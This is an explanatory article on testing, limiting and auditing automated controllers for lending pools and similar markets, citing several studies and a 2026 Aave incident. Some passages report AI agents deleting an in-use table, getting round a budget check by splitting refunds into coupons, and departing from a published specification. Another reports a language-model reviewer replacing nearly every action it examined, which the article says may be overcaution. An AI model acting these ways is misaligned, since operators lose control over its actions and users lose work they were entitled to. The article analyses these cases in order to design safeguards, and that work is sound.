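Operators can also prepare a fallback for each action. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes this for AI agents that issue refunds or change databases. The agent has no credentials of its own and can only propose an action. A fixed program then sorts the proposal into one of seven classes, each with a default that people have set in advance:

| Proposed action | Safe default |
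|---|---|
| Read data, add a record, or make a small payment | The action itself |
| Change a record | Record the difference without applying it |
| Delete something irreversibly | Log the proposed deletion |
| Make a large payment | Draft it for human approval |
| Commit to something with an outsider | Pass the request to a person |

The program estimates a reserve, a cautious figure for how much more the action could lose than its default. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the program subtracts it from the budget and issues a permission. If not, the default takes effect. The permission becomes invalid if the relevant data or rules change before execution. This rule would also cover transactions left pending by a switch.

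If each reserve covers its action's loss with 99.9% probability, total losses over 50 actions stay within total reserves with at least 95% probability. Chen has not yet checked on held-out data whether the individual reserves are large enough to meet the 99.9% condition.

In the live test, three language models each attempted two database tasks five times under every budget. With a budget of 500, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs because the harmful actions needed reserves of roughly 5,700 to 6,400. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five runs, and the third did so in two. The program limits the total at risk but doesn't check whether an action within the budget is a good idea.

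A refund simulation gives a better comparison because it also counts losses from refusing legitimate requests. An unrestricted agent lost $302 on average. A fixed cap on each action allowed 75% of what the agent proposed, weighted by importance, and lost $287. Chen's program, with a budget of 700, allowed 77% and lost $147. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one simulator with five scripted scenarios and invented losses.

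Chen also found that agents could evade the first version by splitting payments. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500, while ten $50 coupons needed none because each counted as a small payment. In the test, the revised version blocked the split by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and calculating the reserve for the whole bundle before paying any of it.

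These defaults mostly assume that waiting is safe, which is reasonable for deleting a table but not for raising an interest rate during a run. If the program drafts the increase for human approval, the old rate stays in force while it waits, so the default is effectively the last accepted value. A formula such as the lending curve would be a better default for a rate.

A system can also update its default as it runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks fallback commands during operation, instead of verifying the fallback in advance, and stores a sequence that has passed the check. The method prevented collisions between simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. A pool could accept a new rate only if it also had a checked plan for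 the next few hours in case the controller failed. The check would need a model of how borrowers and depositors respond, which is much less certain than a model of an aircraft.

A participant could also deliberately trigger Chen's defaults. The amount reserved for an action doesn't return to the budget if the action turns out to be harmless, so someone who makes many legitimate requests can use up the budget and force later requests to their defaults. Separate budgets for each customer would limit the damage, as long as one person can't open many accounts.

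## Testing against adversaries before launch

Limits and fallbacks depend on assumptions about how participants will behave. Operators can check some of those assumptions before launch, starting with cheap tests on old data and ending with a trial that uses a small amount of real money. They need all six tests below because each one misses some faults.

| Test | Faults it can expose | Faults it leaves hidden |
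|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Crashes, misread data, proposals outside the limits | How people would have responded to different settings |
| Simulation with participants who respond | Unstable loops, slow recovery from shocks | Deliberate manipulation |
| Simulation with participants trained to exploit the controller | Manipulation that pays | Moves the simulator lacks, and attacks the training failed to find |
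| The most extreme update the limits allow | Limits that are too loose or contradict each other | Slow harm from ordinary-looking settings |
| Live data without authority | Late data, departures from the specification | Any response to the controller's own settings |
| Small authority | Real responses to real settings | Attacks and instability that appear only at full authority |

### Replaying past data

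In a replay, testers feed the controller historical records and check what it would have set. The records should include past crises, and testers can add gaps, duplicates and wrong units.

*AgileRate* contains a calculation of this kind. In the first days of August 2024, a fall in the price of ether caused over $116 million of liquidations on one Aave market. About $53 million of that came from users who had added collateral just beforehand. A collateral ratio 15% higher would have prevented nearly half of those users' liquidations. The calculation keeps the loans as they were, but a pool that required more collateral would have attracted different ones.

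Rawat names two conditions for treating a log as evidence about a new policy. The first is consistency, which means that the recorded action produces the recorded outcome. The second is sequential exchangeability, which roughly means that the log includes whatever influenced both the past settings and the outcomes. Strategic participants can break the first condition. Borrowers may keep their loans when a fixed curve sets a 7% rate, but repay them at the same rate if they think this will train a learned controller to charge less.

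### Participants who respond

The Princeton lending protocol in *Thinking Fast and Slow* shows what a simulation with responsive participants can test. It has a fast controller for the interest rate and a slow planner for the collateral factor. The fast controller assumes that loans grow or shrink in proportion to the gap between the rate r and the rate r* at which borrowers neither join nor leave:

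relative change in loans = η × (r* − r) + noise

The rate controller fits a straight line to recent data on interest rates and loan growth, then sets the rate at which the line predicts zero growth. If loans grew by 2% at a rate of 5% and shrank by 2% at 7%, the next rate is 6%. Like AgileRate's controller, it sometimes tries a random rate. The slow planner estimates price volatility and the rates that participants could get elsewhere. It then compares about 100 collateral factors and picks the one that best balances utilisation against expected defaults.

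In the team's simulation, the outside borrowing rate changed every 100 steps. The fast controller found each new rate about as quickly with sluggish borrowers as with responsive ones. A kinked curve failed to keep up when borrowers were sluggish, and when they were responsive, its errors drove large amounts of borrowing into or out of the pool. In a separate test with a 50% utilisation target, the planner cut the collateral factor from 0.95 to 0.84. Volatility changed at step 3,000, and by step 3,200 the planner had detected the change and cut the factor to 0.64, which brought utilisation back to about 50%.

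These results concern tracking only. The team simulated no attack, and its borrowers appear to follow the same straight line that the controller fits.

Testers comparing two controllers in a simulator can give both the same random shocks, which usually makes the difference between them easier to measure. Suppose each controller's result varies with a standard deviation of 10 across runs. With separate shocks, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14. With shared shocks and a correlation of 0.8 between the results, it is about 6, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision. If the correlation is negative, sharing shocks makes the difference noisier. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studies this by comparing a simulated tax economy with and without a learned basic income.

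### Measuring an attack

The attacker's profit is its income with the manipulation minus its income from honest behaviour, counting income from money it holds elsewhere. Take the lender from the section on manipulation, which earns 320,000 a year on 10 million. After withdrawing half, it earns 346,000 in the pool and, if outside investments pay 2%, another 100,000, for a profit of 126,000. Profit shows whether anyone has a reason to attack, but not how much harm the attack does. If nobody reacts, this attack raises the rate on 80 million of loans by 4.2 points, which costs borrowers about 3.4 million a year.

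A second measure is how far someone with a given share of the market can shift the parameter. AgileRate calls this the Adversarial Impact Deviation and defines it as the largest expected change in the long-run rate across all the outside rates the strategic participants might have. Testers should measure it at several shares, because the shift can grow faster than the share. On the same illustrative curve, lenders who withdraw 5%, 10% and 20% of deposits raise the rate by 4.2, 8.9 and 20 points if nobody reacts. Because it measures long-run change, it misses short attacks, such as those that use a false collateral price, which needs to last only a moment to work.

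*Thinking Fast and Slow* defines adversarial susceptibility, which applies to controllers that learn from manipulated data:

adversarial susceptibility = expected sum over time of (rate set − rate the controller would set if it knew which data were manipulated)

In the example above, suppose a large borrower repays while the controller tests 5%, so total loans do not grow. The fitted line now crosses zero at 5% instead of 6%, and each step at that rate adds −1 point to the sum. But if the attacker pushes the rate down by a point for 100 steps and then up by a point for 100 steps, the sum is zero. Averaging the absolute differences fixes this and keeps the result from growing with the length of the test.

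The protocol has a robust version meant to make it less susceptible to manipulation. It fits the line, keeps the observations closest to it, adjusts the line using only those, and repeats. (The printed formula reverses the selection described in the text, keeping large values and dropping small ones.) The paper claims that the method tolerates any manipulation affecting less than half of the data, but reports no test of it. A serious gap, described in its limitations section, is that an attacker on a public blockchain can run the same regression privately on many combinations and orderings of transactions, then submit the most profitable one.

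### Households that learn to pay less tax

A controller can look better than it is when it is tested on participants who only respond to its settings. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an economy of up to 10,000 households, with starting conditions from a 2022 US survey of household finances. The government sets income and wealth taxes and its own spending. Each household chooses how much to save and how many hours to work.

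Three kinds of household went through the same 300-step simulated economy, with ten random seeds. Some acted at random, some followed a strategy from a genetic algorithm, and some had been trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learners paid the least tax and had by far the highest utility, while working and consuming less. A tax planner tested only on random households would have expected too much revenue.

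Mi and colleagues call this tax evasion, but avoidance is a better word, because their households cannot hide income. Real taxpayers can hide income, but training in this simulator would never reveal that tactic. In an earlier simulation by Zheng and colleagues, workers similarly learned to time their income, a tactic that analytical tax models had not captured. In both simulations, participants found only tactics that the designers had made possible, so the list of allowed actions matters as much as the learning method. For a lending pool, that list should include splitting funds between accounts, borrowing elsewhere, waiting, and acting together.

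Averages across households can hide who gains. When the government's reward was growth in output, the richest tenth of households had an average utility of 8.7 a year, against about −24 for the middle group and −26 for the poorer half. The richest tenth also supplied about a third as much labour as the middle group. The number of households was a problem too, as only two of the seven learning methods produced a result with 10,000.

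### Training against participants who accept a bounded loss

A planner can also do well against perfect optimisers and badly against slightly imperfect ones. Suppose one setting earns the planner 100 if participants respond as predicted and 50 otherwise, while another earns it 99 either way. Under the first setting, participants earn 100 from the predicted response and 99 from the other. A planner trained against perfect optimisers chooses the first setting, and if participants then give up a single unit by responding differently, the planner earns 50 less.

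Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train a planner for the worst case within a limit. Each agent may hurt the planner as long as its regret, the extra reward it could get by switching to its best fixed action, stays below a bound ε. The training repeats four steps:

1. Copy the agents and train the copies briefly on their own reward alone. The improvement is an estimate of each agent's regret.
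2. If an agent's regret is above ε, raise its weight λ. Otherwise lower it.
3. Run the economy with the original agents and update the planner, slowly, towards higher reward.
4. Update the agents on a mixed reward, (λ × own reward − planner's reward) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 8, an agent that earns 10 while the planner earns 6 gets a mixed reward of about 8.2. With λ = 0, it gets −6 and is rewarded only for lowering the planner's earnings. Step 2 has the opposite sign in the paper, which would make an agent more hostile the more it had already sacrificed. The version above uses the sign that fits the paper's description and results.

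Finding the worst equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is feasible to approximate it in "smooth" games, where there is a limit to how much worse selfish play can be than the best outcome. In congestion games with linear costs, one such class, their method finds an equilibrium at least 40% as harmful as the worst one, up to a small error. Their practical algorithm replaces a key part of this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it loses the guarantee.

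The theory also handles patient agents poorly. For an agent that values each round at γ times the one before, the required ε is its largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, ε is already twice the largest reward. If rewards can fall as far below zero as they rise above it, that is the most an agent can lose in a round, so the planner would have to prepare for any behaviour. Buyers who hold out for hundreds of rounds to train a seller are far more patient than an agent with γ = 0.5.

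As a check, the team let two agents move around a four-by-four grid of payoffs while a passive planner collected a reward. Ordinary training led the agents to a selfish equilibrium that paid them poorly and the planner well. As ε increased, they moved to outcomes that paid them more and the planner less, much as the airport drivers did when they logged off together. When λ was fixed instead of adjusted, the agents never reached those outcomes.

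### What the training gained

The first main experiment used random payoff tables for a planner and three agents, each with seven actions, over 500 steps. Hostile agents had the reward

own reward − Q × planner's reward

and risk-averse agents valued large rewards less. The columns show the planner's average reward against each type:

| Planner trained against | Original agents | Hostile, Q = 0.25 | Hostile, Q = 1 | Slightly risk-averse | More risk-averse |
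|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| Hostile, Q = 0.25 | 143 | 65 | −191 | 236 | 292 |
| Hostile, Q = 1 | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| Slightly risk-averse | −20 | −112 | −222 | 404 | 464 |
| More risk-averse | −53 | −150 | −283 | 465 | 358 |
| Bounded loss, ε = −10 | 227 | 49 | −137 | 265 | 292 |
| Bounded loss, ε = 50 | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

The planner with ε = 50 was best or within the margin of error of the best in every column, although its training used only the original agents' rewards. But it had trained against the same family of attackers as the hostile agents, because dividing the mixed reward in step 4 by a constant gives the hostile reward with Q = 1/λ. The risk-averse agents are therefore a better test of unseen behaviour. With these agents, the planner with ε = 50 clearly beat the one trained on the original agents, while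 the planner with ε = −10 did worse than both.

The second experiment used the AI Economist's simulation. The original taxpayers had a risk aversion η of 0.23 and a randomness setting α of 0.025, and each of the other columns changes one of these. The scores are equality times productivity:

| Tax policy | Original | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | α = 0.25 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
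| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US schedule | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Bounded loss, ε = −30 | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
| AI Economist, trained on original | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Trained on η = 0.11 | 253 | 683 | 506 | 140 | 255 | 129 |
| Trained on η = 0.19 | 308 | 665 | 543 | 82 | 256 | 131 |
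| Trained on η = 0.27 | 339 | 603 | 477 | 137 | 266 | 129 |
| Trained on α = 0.25 | 324 | 625 | 501 | 121 | 263 | 128 |
| Trained on α = 2.5 | 104 | 636 | 246 | 49 | 251 | 135 |

At η = 0.27, the bounded-loss planner scored 164, against 123 for the original AI Economist and 189 for the Saez formula. In the table's other columns, it improved little or not at all on the original AI Economist. According to the caption, the new planner is within a standard error of the best policy for every type of taxpayer, but the table's figures support this only for the original taxpayers. The 15% welfare gain in the abstract matches the comparison with no taxes (375 against 326).

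The selection of runs also makes the results look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues trained nine models per method and dropped the six worst evaluation runs. For their own method, they picked the nine from up to 15 candidates using the taxpayers with η = 0.27, and chose ε using the same taxpayers. In a test of robustness, an operator most needs to see the worst runs. Their method also used 95 processors, compared with 15 for the others.

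I think bounded-loss training is a promising way to generate adversaries, though the evidence for it is decent in small games and weak in the tax economy. I would also include hand-written formulas in any comparison, because they were hard to beat when taxpayers changed.

### Why surviving a weak attacker proves little

The planner trained against mildly hostile agents (Q = 0.25) scored 65 against them but −191 against strongly hostile agents (Q = 1). An operator who tested it only against the mild agents would have approved it. The planner trained against the strongly hostile agents also did poorly against the mild ones, scoring −23. Testers need to train a range of new attackers against the finished controller.

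A failed attack may also mean that the attacker learned badly. Rawat warns that reinforcement learners are sensitive to their starting point and can settle on poor policies without any sign of trouble. Testers can check for this by planting a known weakness, such as a fallback that earns a borrower $3,300 a day for setting off the alarm. If the attacker misses the planted weakness, its failure against the real controller is not evidence that the controller is safe.

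Trying random attacks is a poor substitute for searching for profitable ones. Suppose one in 1,000 possible manipulations is profitable. A tester who tries 1,000 at random has a 37% chance of missing every profitable one, while a real attacker with a copy of the controller can freely try millions and use only the best. The test attacker should therefore have access to the controller's policy, hold a realistic share of the market, plan over a long period and be rewarded according to its actual profit.

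Language-model agents could widen the search, because they can read a controller's rules and suggest moves that nobody coded into the simulator. There is little evidence that they do this well against pricing controllers. In Anthropic's 2025 shop experiment, a language model set the prices, but people did the persuading. Chen's 2026 work on refund agents is closer, because it exposed a loophole, split refunds, of a kind that a model reading the rules might plausibly spot. A sensible arrangement is for the model to propose attacks, an ordinary optimiser to tune the amounts, and the simulator's accounts to determine the profit. If the model finds no successful attack, a different prompt or a newer model might still find one.

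### The most extreme permitted update

Some faults need no clever attacker. After the wstETH failure on Aave in March 2026, LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* proposed checks that work as a checklist for any automated controller:

- Run the exact update on a copy of the live system, and see whether the cap would take effect.
- Confirm that the new cap exceeds the current exchange rate.
- Before approving an agent, work out what happens if it submits the most extreme values its limits allow, and publish the analysis.
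- Do the same for agents already in service, and review their permissions and the contracts they connect to.

Either of the first two checks would have stopped the March update, but they test only the proposed update. The worst-value review also covers updates not yet proposed. It would have shown that changing the timestamp alone could cause an error twice as large as the one that occurred. The review doesn't require access to the agent's code, so it also works for neural networks that nobody can interpret.

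For a controller with several parameters, testers should try combinations of changes. If each of ten parameters can move to its minimum, move to its maximum or stay unchanged, there are 59,049 combinations, which a computer can run through on a simple model of the system. Testers can then run the worst few on the full copy, with simulated liquidators to show which loans would become unsafe. They should repeat the worst update as often as the rate limit allows. They should also test some random values between the extremes, because the most harmful value is not always at an end of the range.

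### From no authority to full authority

Next, the controller runs on live data while the fallback sets the parameter. To avoid wind-up, the controller has to receive the setting that participants face. Testers compare each proposal with the limits and the written specification. LlamaRisk reports that another live Aave agent, which sets the slope of the steep part of the interest curve, departed from its specification during shortages of ether in February 2026. It lowered the slope when it should have raised it, then kept it below the stated minimum for over 125 hours. A run without authority could catch such a fault, but only if it lasted long enough to include a shortage. Such a run gives no evidence about manipulation, because the controller's proposals don't take effect and nobody can profit from influencing them.

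Operators can then give the controller limited authority, such as a small pool, a narrow range or a quarter of each proposed change. Good results at this stage don't rule out attacks or instability after launch. An attack that costs $1,000 a day and would earn $8,000 at full authority is profitable only once the controller has more than an eighth of that authority, so a rational attacker waits until then. Similarly, if the product of gain and response slope is 2.4 at full authority, it is only 0.6 when operators apply a quarter of each change. With fresh data, the loop then settles smoothly in the trial but diverges after launch.

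Operators should therefore repeat the stability calculation and the simulated attacks before granting each new level of authority, and check that they can afford the worst loss at that level. After 300 days without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the daily failure rate is still about 1%, and that assumes the days are independent and no attacker is waiting for the stakes to rise. It is better to require that the controller has operated through particular events, such as a sharp price fall and a wave of withdrawals, before each increase. If the operators retrain the policy, they should start counting days and events again.

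## Auditing the controller in operation

Tests before launch cover the behaviour that testers thought of, in the market as it was then. After launch, operators retrain the controller, participants learn how it reacts, and people adjust its limits. An audit reviews the controller's real decisions to check whether it still does what its operators promised and to see how it affects participants.

### What the log must hold

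An outsider should be able to take one entry from the log, run the same version of the controller on the same inputs, and get the same proposal. For a learned controller in a lending pool, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trigger | 3 March, 14:00 UTC, scheduled hourly update | A missed update looks like a decision to wait |
| Inputs and their sources | Utilisation 92%, from the pool's contract; token price $1.02, median of five named feeds | A false reading looks like a bad decision |
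| Model version and internal state | Fingerprint of the model file, current slope estimates, random seed | A rerun gives a different rate |
| Proposed value | 14% | A controller that keeps hitting its limit looks normal |
| Enforced value | 10% | Nobody knows what borrowers were responding to |
| Limit reached | Maximum rate of 10% | A working limit looks like a fault |
| Reason | Automatic, no human override | A person's decision looks like the controller's |
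| Outcome, added later | Utilisation 84% after 24 hours | Nobody can study the effect |

The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The internal state matters because a controller like AgileRate's carries estimates over from earlier data and sometimes picks a random rate on purpose, so identical inputs can produce different rates.

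The log also needs an entry each time the controller runs and changes nothing. Otherwise an outsider can't tell a deliberate pause from a crash.

An operator who holds the only copy of the log can edit it after an incident. As one safeguard, each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, and someone else can store the latest fingerprint every day. Any later edit to those entries then causes a fingerprint mismatch. A public blockchain gives this protection to the settings that take effect, but not to inputs and proposals that the operator computes on its own machines.

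### Three separate checks

Suppose the operators have published a rule that the borrowing rate will move by at most one percentage point an hour, and the log records a move from 6% to 8% within an hour. Rerunning the model on the logged inputs also gives 8%, so the decision is reproducible, but it breaks the rule. A reproducible move to 7% would have passed both checks, though borrowers might have paid more for no useful change in utilisation.

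To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the log and access to the controller. Checking that the decision followed the published rule requires only the rule, the enforced settings and the conditions at the time, as long as the rule contains exact numbers. The effect on participants is the hardest to check, because the log does not show what would have happened at another rate. If utilisation falls after a rate rise, for example, the cause may be the end of a busy spell. Randomised rate changes give the best comparison, followed by similar pools that kept the old setting. The auditor should also split the result by group, since small borrowers can lose heavily even when the average effect is small.

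An auditor can rerun a random sample of decisions rather than all of them. If 1% of a year's hourly decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision. Faults tend to cluster in crises, so the auditor should also check every decision that reached a limit, followed a human override or came during a shortage.

### Detecting a slow drift

A single rate below the published minimum is a breach, and auditors can detect it without statistics. Slow manipulation is harder to notice because each day's data look ordinary. One way to detect it is with a cumulative sum, a standard tool in factory quality control.

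Suppose an auditor uses a frozen copy of the controller's model to forecast a pool's total loans each day, and records x, the number of millions by which actual loans fall short. In normal times x averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The auditor keeps a running total

new total = max(0, old total + x − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the total back towards zero in normal times, while a lasting shortfall of 1 million pushes it up by about half a million a day. In this example, a large borrower starts holding back on day 4 to lower the rate:

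| Day | Shortfall | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 5.3 |

The alarm goes off on day 8 with a threshold of 4 and on day 10 with a threshold of 5. A rule that requires a single shortfall above 3 million would not have triggered an alarm at any point.

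A lower threshold catches the borrower sooner but raises more false alarms. If the daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the averages are roughly:

| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a 1 million shortfall | Days to detect a 2 million shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total above 3 | 118 | 6 | 3 |
| Running total above 4 | 336 | 8 | 3 |
| Running total above 5 | 930 | 10 | 4 |
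| Single shortfall above 3 | 741 | 44 | 6 |

The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose one real fault occurs a year and costs $1,000 a day until someone detects it. If a false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time, a threshold of 4 is the cheapest of the three, at about $10,600 a year. If each alarm automatically starts the fallback and a false alarm costs $10,000, a threshold of 5 is better, at about $14,000 a year compared with $19,000 for a threshold of 4. Operators can use both thresholds, the lower to alert staff and the higher to switch to the fallback.

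False alarms become more frequent as monitors are added. Twenty independent monitors with a threshold of 4 together produce one about every 17 days. False alarms are more frequent in real markets than in the table, because one busy day often follows another. Operators should run the rule on old records and count the alarms before relying on it.

The copy of the model has to stay frozen, because a model that keeps learning soon adapts to the shortfall and its errors shrink back towards zero. The running total also catches some errors that the robust estimator AgileRate tested would miss. That estimator gives full weight to any error below 1.96 standard deviations, so a borrower who keeps every error at 1.5 passes it each day, but pushes the running total past 4 on the fifth day. A borrower who keeps every error at 0.5 escapes both checks, but also moves the rate less.

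### A reviewer for a badly chosen objective

Auditing after the fact leaves a bad setting in force until someone notices. *SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a language model can review a learned controller's actions as they happen. Its simulated market covers 50 solar installations in five Chinese cities over the 720 hours of April 2026. The weather data are real, and the rest are synthetic. Of the 36,000 generation records, 1,800 are false reports that the team planted.

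Each hour, the controller chooses three numbers: the share it allocates to rewards, the share it puts into liquidity (the energy available to buyers), and the rate at which it destroys, or "burns", tokens. The higher the first two, the more invalid supply it backs. Artificial liquidity is the part of the available energy that rests on invalid reports:

artificial liquidity = liquidity share × (reward share + liquidity share) / 0.98 × invalid supply

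The team trained three reinforcement learners. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update can change the policy, soft actor-critic (SAC) encourages varied actions, and a deep Q-network (DQN) picks from 125 combinations of settings. The reward rises with the energy buyers receive and falls with unmet demand, shrinking liquidity, abrupt changes, unequal treatment of cities and the backing of invalid supply. In a second version, the team removed the penalty for backing invalid supply.

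The reviewer worked only after training. At the start of each simulated day, a language model set a range for each of the three numbers. During the day, it examined an action when a warning signal went off, and could approve the action or replace it. These are the average amounts of artificial liquidity per day, in megawatt-hours:

| Learner | Penalty, no reviewer | Penalty and reviewer | No penalty, no reviewer | No penalty, reviewer |
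|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.1453 | 0.1379 | 0.2238 | 0.1977 |
| SAC | 0.0686 | 0.0759 | 0.1925 | 0.1908 |
| DQN | 0.1298 | 0.1406 | 0.1874 | 0.1820 |

Removing the penalty raised artificial liquidity for the three learners by 0.0785, 0.1238 and 0.0576 without the reviewer, and by 0.0598, 0.1149 and 0.0413 with it. For SAC and DQN, the increases were smaller with the reviewer partly because it had raised the starting level. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. For policies trained without the penalty, the reviewer cut artificial liquidity by 12%, 1% and 3%, while training with the penalty and no reviewer cut it by 35%, 64% and 31%.

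The reviewer could make a large difference in a single hour. In one example from Ou and colleagues, PPO proposed a liquidity share of 0.931 and the reviewer reduced it to 0.200. By the formula above, this cuts artificial liquidity in that hour by about 95%. But a policy with the wrong objective pushes in the same direction every hour, and the reviewer examined only 27% to 30% of the hours.

The audit examined more hours, 34% to 37%, when the policies had been trained with the penalty and were less harmful. Three of the four warning signals depend only on market data: many invalid reports, a shortage of verified supply, and a high expected price impact from trading. The fourth responds to abrupt changes in the controller's settings. Policies trained without the penalty changed their settings more smoothly, so the audit examined them less often even though they backed more invalid supply.

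### What a high revision rate means

With the penalty in place, the reviewer replaced about 96% of the actions it examined, yet artificial liquidity fell by 0.0074 for PPO and rose by 0.0073 for SAC and 0.0109 for DQN. All three changes are smaller than their standard deviations across runs (0.0216, 0.0110 and 0.0252). These small average effects may still be real, because an average over 90 pairs of runs is more precise than a single run. But the runs all come from one month of data and three random seeds.

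The daily ranges may have contributed to the increases. With the reviewer, the average liquidity share rose from 0.43 to 0.47 for SAC and from 0.52 to 0.58 for DQN. The lowest liquidity shares also rose, from about 0.20 to 0.25, which suggests that the language model often set a minimum above the share the learner would otherwise have set. But PPO's artificial liquidity fell even though its liquidity share rose too, so timing must also matter.

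A reviewer that changes nearly every action may be detecting real danger or may just be overly cautious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are harmful. A reviewer that replaces 95% of actions regardless of risk stops 95 harmful ones but also replaces 855 harmless ones. Another reviewer that replaces 80 harmful actions and 45 harmless ones has a revision rate of only 12.5%, but most of its changes are useful. To tell such reviewers apart, testers have to include actions they already know to be safe or harmful. Ou and colleagues plan a test with safe actions, which they say should separate risk detection from overly conservative defaults. They also describe a rule-based reviewer that uses the same warning signals, but report no results for it, so it is unclear what the language model added.

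The records behind these results are detailed enough to show problems in the experiment itself. Under the published rule, a supply shortage always triggers a review. The shortage condition held in 44% of hours, yet the reviewer never examined more than 37% of hours. The paper does not explain the difference. The published PPO example also lists a "supply gap" of 1.97 among the elevated risk signals, although the paper defines a positive gap as a surplus.

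The log keeps every output from the language model, so outsiders can replay what happened. They may not be able to reproduce the review, because the same hosted model can answer differently when it is run again. The model also writes a reason for each change, but only the numbers take effect, and a plausible reason is weak evidence of how the model chose them.

A simpler remedy in this simulation would have been to drop rejected reports before they reached the market. The simulation had already marked all the planted reports as rejected, so this would have reduced artificial liquidity to zero for every learner. In practice, false reports don't come with labels, and detecting them is the hard part. The market data also include no strategic responses to the controller, so the experiment gives no evidence about producers who learn to send reports that the reviewer will accept.

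### Aave's Slope2 agent in February 2026

The best-documented dispute over a live controller concerns Aave's Slope2 Risk Oracle, which Chaos Labs ran. It adjusted "slope2", the extra interest that borrowers pay between the kink of the lending curve and full utilisation, so despite its name it supplied settings rather than outside data. The controller was rule-based, since its published rule is a formula, but outsiders could not inspect the code that applied it.

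Chaos Labs described the design in *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025). While utilisation u is above the kink, slope2 grows:

new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(k × (u − kink) / (1 − kink) × time)

Once utilisation falls below the kink, slope2 shrinks gradually towards a floor. The growth constant k comes from simulations and market data. An outsider who doesn't know k can't calculate the correct slope2, but can check whether it moves in the right direction, because any positive k makes slope2 rise while utilisation is above the kink.

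LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) compared this design with the public record for ether on Aave's main market, where slope2 started at 8%:

| Time (UTC) | Utilisation | Slope2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | 92.53%, above the kink of 92% | 8% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | 95.42% | Cut to 6.5% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | Above the kink | Raised to 8.36% |
| 7 February, 11:00 | Above the kink | Raised to 9.75% |
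| 7 February, 15:00 | 93.82%; Chaos Labs moves the kink to 94% | 9.75% |
| 12 February, 05:00 | Below the kink | Falls below 8% |
| 13 February, 11:00 | Below the kink | 6.73% |
| 14 February, 15:00 | Rises above the kink | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | 99.85% | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | Above the kink | Raised to 9.15% |

LlamaRisk took 8% to be the floor and counted 125 consecutive hours below it. However, the start and end times it gives are only 101 hours apart, and adding the 14 hours on 6 and 7 February gives 115. The error doesn't affect its main complaint that the agent lowered slope2 in the first shortage and waited 43 hours to raise it in the second.

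Chaos Labs replied to LlamaRisk's analysis, denying that the agent had departed from its specification. It said that 8% was a starting value rather than a fixed floor, and that the cut to 6.5% was a deliberate response to a fall in returns from staking ether. It also said that the agent skipped small updates, and that its algorithm slowed the increase during the second shortage because higher rates could have forced borrowers to sell. Chaos Labs promised to report parameter changes promptly. Another forum member then repeated LlamaRisk's request for a full timeline with the exact constants, but nobody posted one in the thread.

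The record mostly supports LlamaRisk's position on the floor. LlamaRisk quotes the published design as keeping slope2 "always clamped within predefined limits". The 8% figure comes from a later post, according to which slope2 would start at its minimum in each market, so outsiders had good reason to treat 8% as the floor. The 2025 proposal did allow for new floors, but recalibration was to follow a regular, documented process, and Chaos Labs published its explanation only after LlamaRisk had found the cut. The proposal also requires the cost of borrowing above the kink to rise the longer a shortage lasts. A cut during a shortage contradicts that requirement, whatever the reason. A log entry from 6 February with the reason and the constants then in force could have settled the dispute.

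It is less certain that the departure caused harm. At the time of the second shortage, the curve's maximum rate was 9.18%. With a slope2 of 8%, it would have been 10.45%. LlamaRisk also compares the 9.18% with 22.45% under the old fixed slope2 of 20%, but most of that gap comes from the lower starting value that Chaos Labs had published in advance. If slope2 had started at 8%, the rate limit would have allowed at most two increases, to 16%, before a depositor withdrew about $139 million late on 14 February.

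LlamaRisk's earlier research, posted under the *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* proposal, suggests that the missing 1.27 points mattered little. In data from summer 2025, the research found that repayments of ether jumped when the rate passed 4%, but found no clear effect at 6.5%, probably because the most sensitive borrowers had already left. The only comparison with a pool outside the agent's control comes from Chaos Labs (2026), which described an ether market on the Plasma network where slope2 was fixed and utilisation stayed at 99% to 100% for over 24 hours. That market was much smaller, and a single case can't show which design works better.

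Chaos Labs reported that depositors withdrew over 600,000 ether from 2 February, that debt fell by about 340,000, and that high utilisation caused no bad debt. None of this shows how a rising slope2 would have performed.

### Access for independent auditors

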